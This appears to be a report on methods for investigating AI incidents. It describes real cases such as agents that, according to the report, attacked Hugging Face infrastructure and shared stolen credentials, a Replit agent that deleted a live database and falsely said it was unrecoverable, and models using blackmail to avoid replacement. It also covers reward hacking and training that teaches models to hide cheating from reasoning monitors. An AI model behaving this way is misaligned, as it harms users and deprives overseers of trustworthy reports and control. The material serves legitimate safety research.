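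A model's server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and for speed the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference may change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then diverge. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason that nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero.

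The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the new operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a later slowdown figure of about 34%, although this is a headline number from a company that sells a code-editing model.

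The fix helps an investigator only if the operator was already using it when the incident happened. If the operator also logged the seed, it could repeat even a randomly sampled run exactly on the same hardware and software. Without the fix, the batch sizes of the original run are almost certainly lost, and investigators have to compare how often a behaviour occurs because they can't expect to reproduce it on demand.

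The agent's surroundings change too. By the time the shop's owner tries a replay, the database contains a restored table with a new date, and a web page the agent read may have changed. Investigators can supply the recorded replies instead of live ones, but only while the model makes the same requests as the original agent. If it makes a new request, they need a simulated database, which may differ from the real one in a way that affects the result. If the provider has retired the checkpoint, they can only replay the run on a different model.

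### How many clean runs it takes

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate of the behaviour | Missed in 10 runs | Missed in 100 runs | Missed in 300 runs | Missed in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

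If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it won't appear in 100 runs. As a rule of thumb, n runs without the behaviour rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so after 300 such runs the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find from scratch. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 led to an attack on a real organisation. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack. Starting from the transcript of a run that went wrong should take far fewer runs, because the transcript already contains many of the conditions that made the behaviour likely.

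The same arithmetic applies to altered replays. Suppose the shop's agent deletes the table in one run out of 50. The owner renames the table and sees no deletions in 100 runs. Even if the name made no difference, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no deletions (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 200 runs, that chance falls to about 2%.

Repeating a replay doesn't help if the replay leaves out whatever triggered the incident. If the agent deleted the table because of a sentence on a web page that has since changed, the agent may never delete the table in the replay, however many times the owner runs it.

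### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) later attributed them to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

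The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. An investigator who did could still have wrongly concluded that the change caused the fault, when it only increased the number of requests affected by a fault that was already 24 days old.

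A wrong setting caused the second fault, which began on 25 August. Servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The symptom was distinctive, and Anthropic identified the fault and reversed the setting on 2 September.

The third fault was the hardest to find. To choose each token, the software used a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

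The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, so engineers learned very little from repeating a user's request. A small test program made the explanation convincing because it triggered the bug without a conversation or a full model.

Anthropic added to its public explanation as it investigated. On 9 September it reported on its status page that it had resolved two unrelated bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025). It was still looking into complaints about Claude Opus 4.1, which neither bug explained. The post-mortem of 17 September also described the character fault, which had affected Opus 4.1 and may explain those complaints.

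Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The other two faults had also affected Sonnet 4 in the same weeks, so its recovery doesn't show whether the compiler fault contributed. The investigation was slower because Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline and its privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

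A similar incident occurred in spring 2026, when users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The early reports were again hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One deliberately reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its actions. Anthropic's own testers were running nearly the same product as customers, but two unrelated experiments hid this bug from them. Because of these small differences, their attempts to reproduce the bug failed, and finding the cause took more than a week.

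The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, and Anthropic does not give the number of runs. However, the drop appeared in both models it tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

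Customers can make the before-and-after comparison themselves. LeadDev reports that a user named Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them straight away. She did this weeks into the complaints, before Anthropic gave its explanation. Her analysis showed that the agent's behaviour had changed, but only Anthropic could search its own changes for the cause.

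### GPT-4o: a rollback without an experiment

OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o became so flattering in April 2025 also developed in stages. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, blamed a system message with unintended effects. In its announcement of 29 April, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

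OpenAI's rollback of the update, which began on 28 April, was the closest thing to a decisive test. If the older version flatters less, the cause lies somewhere in the update. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which changes mattered. OpenAI names three (the use of feedback, memory and fresher data) and says there were others. Testing every combination of just those three would require eight versions of the model. OpenAI reports no such experiment and calls its explanation an early assessment.

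The evidence that the changes did harm only in combination is also weak. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested individually, but also that none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. One change could have caused most of the flattery on its own without anyone noticing. Some expert testers did feel the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

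OpenAI had also changed the system prompt on the night before the rollback, which it says reduced much of the harm. That change was useful for containment but provides little evidence about the cause, because OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training and the new prompt evidently suppressed some of it anyway.

### Grok: an experiment without published results

xAI did report an experiment. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced this to a software update late on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours.

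xAI began investigating the next morning and used ablations to find out which of the instructions were responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The result is plausible, since a chatbot that copies the tone of an extremist post is likely to produce an extremist reply. But the statement gives no rates, so nobody outside xAI can tell how much each line contributed or whether the behaviour required all three.

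In a 12 July post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Elon Musk instead emphasised the underlying model. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the model. Both accounts could be right, because the three lines may have had this effect only on a model already prone to such replies. Giving the same lines to another model would test this. Musk had also announced a significant improvement to Grok on 4 July, which is a second change shortly before the behaviour appeared.

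xAI's explanation of the "white genocide" replies in May was less informative. It blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, as it had for an incident in February, but did not disclose who had made the change or how. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that the company had not clarified whether the same change lay behind replies in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. A congressional letter, U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), takes xAI to have said that it did. xAI could settle this easily by asking Grok about the Holocaust many times with and without the altered prompt. No replay, however, can identify the person who altered it.

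### OpenAI's tests after the intrusion

For the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI reports two patterns in how its agents behaved and one experiment. The first pattern is the predominance of unsolved tasks on the message board. The 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks supplied 93% of the tasks discussed there, and relative to their numbers they were about 47 times as likely to come up as the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

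Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance. The agents did not choose their tasks, so troublesome agents can't have picked the hard ones. Something about those tasks probably led agents to the board, but the figures don't show what. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but it also keeps the agent working longer, with more time to come across the board.

The second pattern is that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. OpenAI set those budgets, so the comparison could be close to an experiment if each budget was tested on the same tasks. OpenAI shows the rates in a chart but doesn't say whether the tasks were the same or how many runs each rate is based on. If larger budgets did cause the difference, the reason could be that longer runs gave agents more chances to find the board, or that agents turned to forbidden methods as they ran out of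 legitimate ideas.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt that customers get. One passage attributes this drop to the ChatGPT harness. Another reports a similar drop for the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, compared with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

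This is better evidence of cause than either pattern, because OpenAI itself changed the conditions. An effect of that size would mean the behaviour depends heavily on the model's setup. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't publish the starting rate or the number of runs, and both matter for a claim about rare events. If the starting rate were 5%, a hundredfold drop would bring it to 0.05%, and it would take about 6,000 runs without the behaviour to establish that the rate was no higher. As with GPT-4o, a prompt can suppress a behaviour without having anything to do with how the behaviour arose.

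OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they run, on recorded transcripts from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This kind of replay doesn't require the original model, but it can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. If the system had blocked their first attempt, they might have tried something it would not have flagged.

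More importantly, OpenAI does not name the model it used in the harness experiment. It had restricted access to the research model behind most of the attack, so the hundredfold drop may have been measured on GPT-5.6 Sol or some other model. A prompt that keeps Sol within bounds might have much less effect on the more persistent research model.

With access to the locked model, investigators could run it on solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without a message board, while holding the reasoning budget constant. That would separate explanations that can't be told apart from the two patterns alone. If 4% of agents joined the board under one condition, 75 runs of that condition would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one agent join. Comparing the conditions reliably would take several hundred runs of each.

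Such an experiment could use the saved copy of the board as a fixed background for one agent at a time, but it could not repeat the whole attack. About 1,200 agents were reading and answering one another's messages in July, so a small difference in one agent's first message could change what all the others did next.

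## Evidence about why the model acted

Altered replays can show that a vague instruction or an impossible task makes an action more likely, but not how the model got from the instruction to the action. To study this, investigators can read what the model wrote before acting, question it afterwards, or measure its internal calculations.

### What the agents wrote before attacking

A complete transcript already contains the chain of thought, so using this evidence only requires reading it. The reader, often another AI model, reports what information and goals the agent seems to have had.

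Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check between 10 and 30 transcripts to learn whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was forbidden. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and the team saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

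Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, though some agents held back a little. One had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through a compromised account. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the second agent seemed to accept the veto.

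Across the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the team found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a person, though they didn't look for one, and some raised the matter on the message board instead.

The team also had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and their analysis model tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

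Some kinds of statement in the text are stronger evidence than others. If an agent wrote that its user authorised only the target server, it had that information when it acted, which is strong evidence against the explanation that it misunderstood its instructions. A statement that excuses the behaviour deserves more suspicion, as Anthropic found after relying on Claude's statements that its targets were simulated. The absence of a statement is even weaker evidence, because an agent that wrote nothing about alerting a human may still have considered it.

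### Tracing the behaviour back through training

OpenAI used the same kind of evidence to study how the behaviour arose. It searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs for behaviour like that seen in July. Many of these runs came from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

In one such task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time.

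OpenAI then measured how often such behaviour occurred during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the attack. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased over the part of the run that OpenAI charted. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

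OpenAI says these behaviours arose because training rewarded them. It also believes the communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official collaboration tool.

An invented example shows how a reward could have this effect. Suppose an agent probes its surroundings in 20 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, while its other attempts succeed 30% of the time. Attempts with probing account for 12 of the 306 successes, or 3.9%. If training only made the model imitate its successes, the share of attempts with probing would almost double in one round, from 2% to 3.9%. If probing didn't improve the success rate, that share would stay at 2%.

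The explanation is plausible and fits the rising rates, but the rates could also rise if later tasks had more broken tools, or if the model became easier to catch because it was more explicit about what it was doing. OpenAI could begin to distinguish these possibilities by checking in its existing records whether attempts with probing earned more reward than other attempts at the same task.

Researchers are starting to make such measurements systematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It appeared in December, so OpenAI's investigators could not have used the published version in August.

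### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

Investigators can't assume that a model's written reasoning includes everything that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model mentioned using the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

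One model was trained in settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These results are a serious warning, but a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down. Planning a long intrusion that way would be much harder. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied tasks that models could do only by reasoning in writing. In one, described by METR (2025), a model had to solve a hard science question while making its reasoning appear to be about a different subject. The Gemini models in the DeepMind study could not fool a monitor without substantial help. METR found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic struggled too.

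This makes reasoning text better evidence of how an agent carried out its plan than of why it preferred that plan. The July agents needed text to keep track of credentials, servers and one another's messages. If training had already given them a tendency to favour finishing the task over staying in scope, they may not have needed to write anything about that preference to act on it.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. But when the researchers rewarded the model for reasoning that the monitor didn't flag, the model learned, after enough of this training, to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

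Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

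The comparison run makes this much better evidence than the rise alone. It also shows how training can change what an investigator should conclude when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose half of all runs involve a shortcut, and the reasoning in one run mentions none. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, as at the start of Google's run, there is a 10% chance that the model took one anyway (0.112 / 1.112). If 36.4% go unmentioned, as at the end, the chance is 27% (0.364 / 1.364).

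Investigators should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid doing so, which makes the July transcripts more credible. They also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own chain of thought and found none, although an agent skilled at such manipulation might not have written down its plan.

Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text on request. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on CoTControl, a test of this ability, and that the test didn't exist when Google released the model. An investigator relying on the model's reasoning at that time would not have had this result to warn them that the model could control what it wrote there.

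Some newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth". In general, a model that uses this technique runs some of its layers several times before producing the next token, and the extra passes leave no text for an investigator to read.

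### Asking the model afterwards

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates an answer using the question and whatever part of the transcript is still in its context. It keeps no separate record of its earlier calculations. If the shop's owner pasted the transcript into a new conversation, the model might explain the deletion much as any other reader would.

An agent's statements about an incident can be false. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, despite instructions not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, and that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

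Lemkin could check the agent's statement about recovery, which was wrong, but nobody could check its statement about panic in the same way. The agent may have made a plausible claim about a system it hadn't tested, so the error doesn't prove that it was lying. But if Lemkin had believed the claim, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

A model that answers correctly may still describe its method incorrectly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

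There is some evidence that models can report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity while it was running, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing.

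In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. The model evidently consulted its internal state, but this led it to a false account of why the word was there.

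Developers can train models to give better reports. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write a separate report after each answer and rewarded the report only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The method is promising for finding out what an agent did, since researchers can compare the confession with the run. It helps less with motives, because researchers have no independent record of the true reason and so can't tell which explanation to reward.

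A model's explanation of its own actions is most useful as a source of ideas to test. Investigators can repeat neutral questions and check whether the answers agree. They can also give the same transcript to a different model. If the second model offers the same explanation, the first model's answer probably reflects what anyone could infer from the transcript rather than special access to its own workings.

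### Measurements inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers break these down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as a city or a tone of voice. Three methods use the model's internals to look for causes.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
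| Comparing features | Activations before and after training | The features that changed most | Strengthening or weakening a feature and observing the behaviour |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and the model's output | A diagram of the features that led to the output | Suppressing or swapping features in selected examples |
| Training-data attribution | An output and the training data | Training examples ranked by estimated effect | Retraining without some examples, mostly with small models |

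Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, compares GPT-4o's features before and after such training. One feature that had become much more active was associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them.

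The researchers changed the feature and saw the effect, which is strong evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour. However, they already knew which training had caused the problem and had a clean copy of the model from before that training, and an investigator may have neither.

An attribution graph looks at a single output in more detail. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how to build one:

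1. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using features that people can interpret.
2. They run the prompt and calculate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output.
3. They remove the weakest connections and group related features.
4. They change some of those features in the real model to see whether the output changes as predicted.

For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a feature for Texas. Replacing the Texas feature with the features for California changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

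The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a graph for a few dozen words could take hours to interpret. The July transcripts were often millions of tokens long, but investigators could still study one decision, such as the step where an agent first used a stolen credential, if other evidence showed which step mattered.

Training-data attribution tries to find the examples from which a model learned a behaviour. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied one version to models with up to 52 billion weights. Leaving out the approximations that make it affordable, the score of a training example z for an output q is:

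score(z) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and ∇L lists how much L would change with each weight. If the lists for z and q point in similar directions, training on z also made q more likely. H describes how the lists change as the weights change, and H⁻¹ corrects for some weights being easier to move than others.

Grosse and colleagues found that outputs usually did not come from only a few training examples. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the model generates its own attempts. Removing one early attempt would slightly change the model and therefore its later attempts. The score can help investigators choose which rewarded attempts to examine, but it can't show that the agents would have behaved well without them.

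Anthropic tested several methods together in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the system gave such recipes higher scores. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective within three days. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

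The result supports giving investigators deeper access, but it can't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, used an AI agent to investigate a larger set of 56 models with planted behaviours. Internal measurements sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways.

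Anthropic has used measurements of a model's internal activity to investigate real misbehaviour. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes episodes in which earlier versions of the model broke rules and hid the evidence. During these episodes, features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. This suggests that the model represented its actions as deceptive, but it does not prove a motive, since such a feature might also become active when a model merely reads about concealment.

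For the Hugging Face attack, neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report any measurement inside the models. Wijk and colleagues could not have made one on the main model, because OpenAI had locked it.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation written to fit the transcript is only speculation until someone has tried to prove it wrong. To test it, investigators need to identify a result that it predicts and other explanations do not, then look for that result in new runs.

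In the shop's transcript, the model remarked that the table looked like a leftover copy. To test whether that was why it deleted the table, investigators could remove the remark, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and count the deletions. If the model deletes the table as often as it does with the remark included, the remark probably wasn't the reason. But the model may write the same thought again in other words, so investigators have to keep generating new text until the thought no longer appears.

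Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Thought Branches* to study test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The models often write about protecting themselves before they choose blackmail, but removing those sentences had little effect on how often they chose it. The written statements about self-preservation, at least, weren't causing the decision, although a reader of the transcripts would naturally have taken self-preservation for the motive.

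*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the two faults Anthropic identified in its models as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. New runs could also test whether Anthropic identified them correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of Mythos 5's nine AISI transcripts in depth and then the other eight.

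If Claude's reasoning was motivated, it should judge the evidence differently when it has something to gain. Investigators could test the same model in two settings that contain the same signs that a target is real. In the first, the model only has to say whether the target is real. In the second, it has to attack the target to complete its task. If it recognises that the target is real in 90 of 100 runs in the first setting but only 40 of 100 in the second, the task is distorting its judgement. If it does badly in both, it has trouble recognising real systems, and better information in the prompt might fix that. If it recognises that the target is real in both and attacks anyway, the problem is its willingness to do harm.

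Testing OpenAI's explanation would require a more expensive experiment. The company could return to a checkpoint from before the probing increased and repeat that part of the training without rewarding attempts that involved probing. It could then give the original and retrained models the same impossible tasks, with a simulated message board and no network connection. If the retrained model probed and joined the board much less often, that would be strong evidence that the rewards had caused the behaviour. If it did so just as often, OpenAI would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the tasks or in earlier training. Using a smaller model would make the experiment cheaper, but that model might lack the persistence that kept the July agents working for days.

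## Causal analysis methods from accident investigation

An altered replay or a retraining experiment can show that one condition made a harmful action more likely. Most accidents have many such conditions, and investigators still have to decide which to report as causes and how far back to look. Aviation investigators have dealt with this problem for decades. Their basic tool is the counterfactual question of whether the accident would probably have happened without a given condition.

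*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on an airliner that suddenly pitched nose-down, counts a condition as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the harm would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. At the shop whose agent deleted a live table, the agent's permission to delete passes the first test. The lack of a quick way to restore the table passes the second. If the employee used the live database's address because nobody had set up a test copy, the lack of one passes the third.

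The third test lets investigators work back from the accident to earlier decisions. The definition sets no stopping point, so they need a method for deciding where to look.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

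| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
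| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By then, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

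By a rough calculation, the system would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been just early enough.

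Few investigators of language models will have a record this informative. Uber's software stored its classifications and predicted paths as explicit values, but a language model has no field that holds its current estimate of whether a target is real.

Even so, investigators could not determine the causes from the log alone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Investigators had to study the company to find these factors.

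### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason explained accidents in organisations as the failure of several defences at once. In his model, often called the Swiss cheese model, the defences are a row of slices with holes that open, close and move, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors by the people operating the system, and others are latent conditions that designers and managers created long before the accident.

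The Tempe crash fits this pattern well. The operator's inattention was the active failure. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving, which the NTSB found "removed a layer of safety redundancy". The company was also testing with only one operator in each car.

Independent layers are valuable because their failure rates multiply. If each of three layers fails once in 100 dangerous situations, all three fail together once in a million. But the layers in Tempe were not independent. The software usually drove well, which gave the operator, the next layer, less reason to keep watching.

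Aviation investigators have turned Reason's idea into a checklist, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. As Ezell and colleagues describe it, the system sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. This reminds investigators to look beyond the last person involved, but it gives them less help in working out how one level affected another.

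### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on those interactions. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a program. It gives instructions, receives feedback, and acts on its picture of what it controls. An accident can happen because that picture is wrong, even if every component works as its designers intended.

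In Tempe, three assumptions were wrong at the same moment. The software treated an object as stationary, the operator apparently trusted the car to deal with the road, and Uber's safety plan depended on the operator being attentive.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents in this way. It has five main steps, shown here for the shop.

1. **Define the loss and the hazard.** The loss is that customers cannot get refunds. The hazard is the dangerous state that allowed it: an agent could irreversibly delete data that another program needed. Investigators also list the events and turn each into a question. They write "Why did the agent not learn that the refund program used the table?" instead of "The agent failed to check", which already assigns blame.
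2. **Draw the control structure.** The owner sets rules for the employee, the employee instructs the agent, and the agent changes the database through the harness. The supplier shapes the agent's behaviour from outside. For each link, investigators note what feedback comes back.
3. **Ask why each controller acted as it did.** The aim is to find out what made the action seem reasonable with the information available at the time.
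4. **Look for systemic factors.** These affect several controllers at once, such as poor communication, cost pressure, or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
5. **Make recommendations.** Each one should correct a weakness in the control structure, have somebody responsible for it, and include a way to check later whether it worked.

The third step usually takes the most work. Suppose the shop's inquiry finds the following.

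| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deleted a table in use | The table's name contained "old", and no tool listed the programs that read it |
| Employee | Connected the agent to live data | The screen did not show which database was connected |
| Owner | Let the agent delete without approval | Three months of weekly runs had gone well |
| Supplier | Released a model that rarely asks before deleting | Customers had complained about too many questions |

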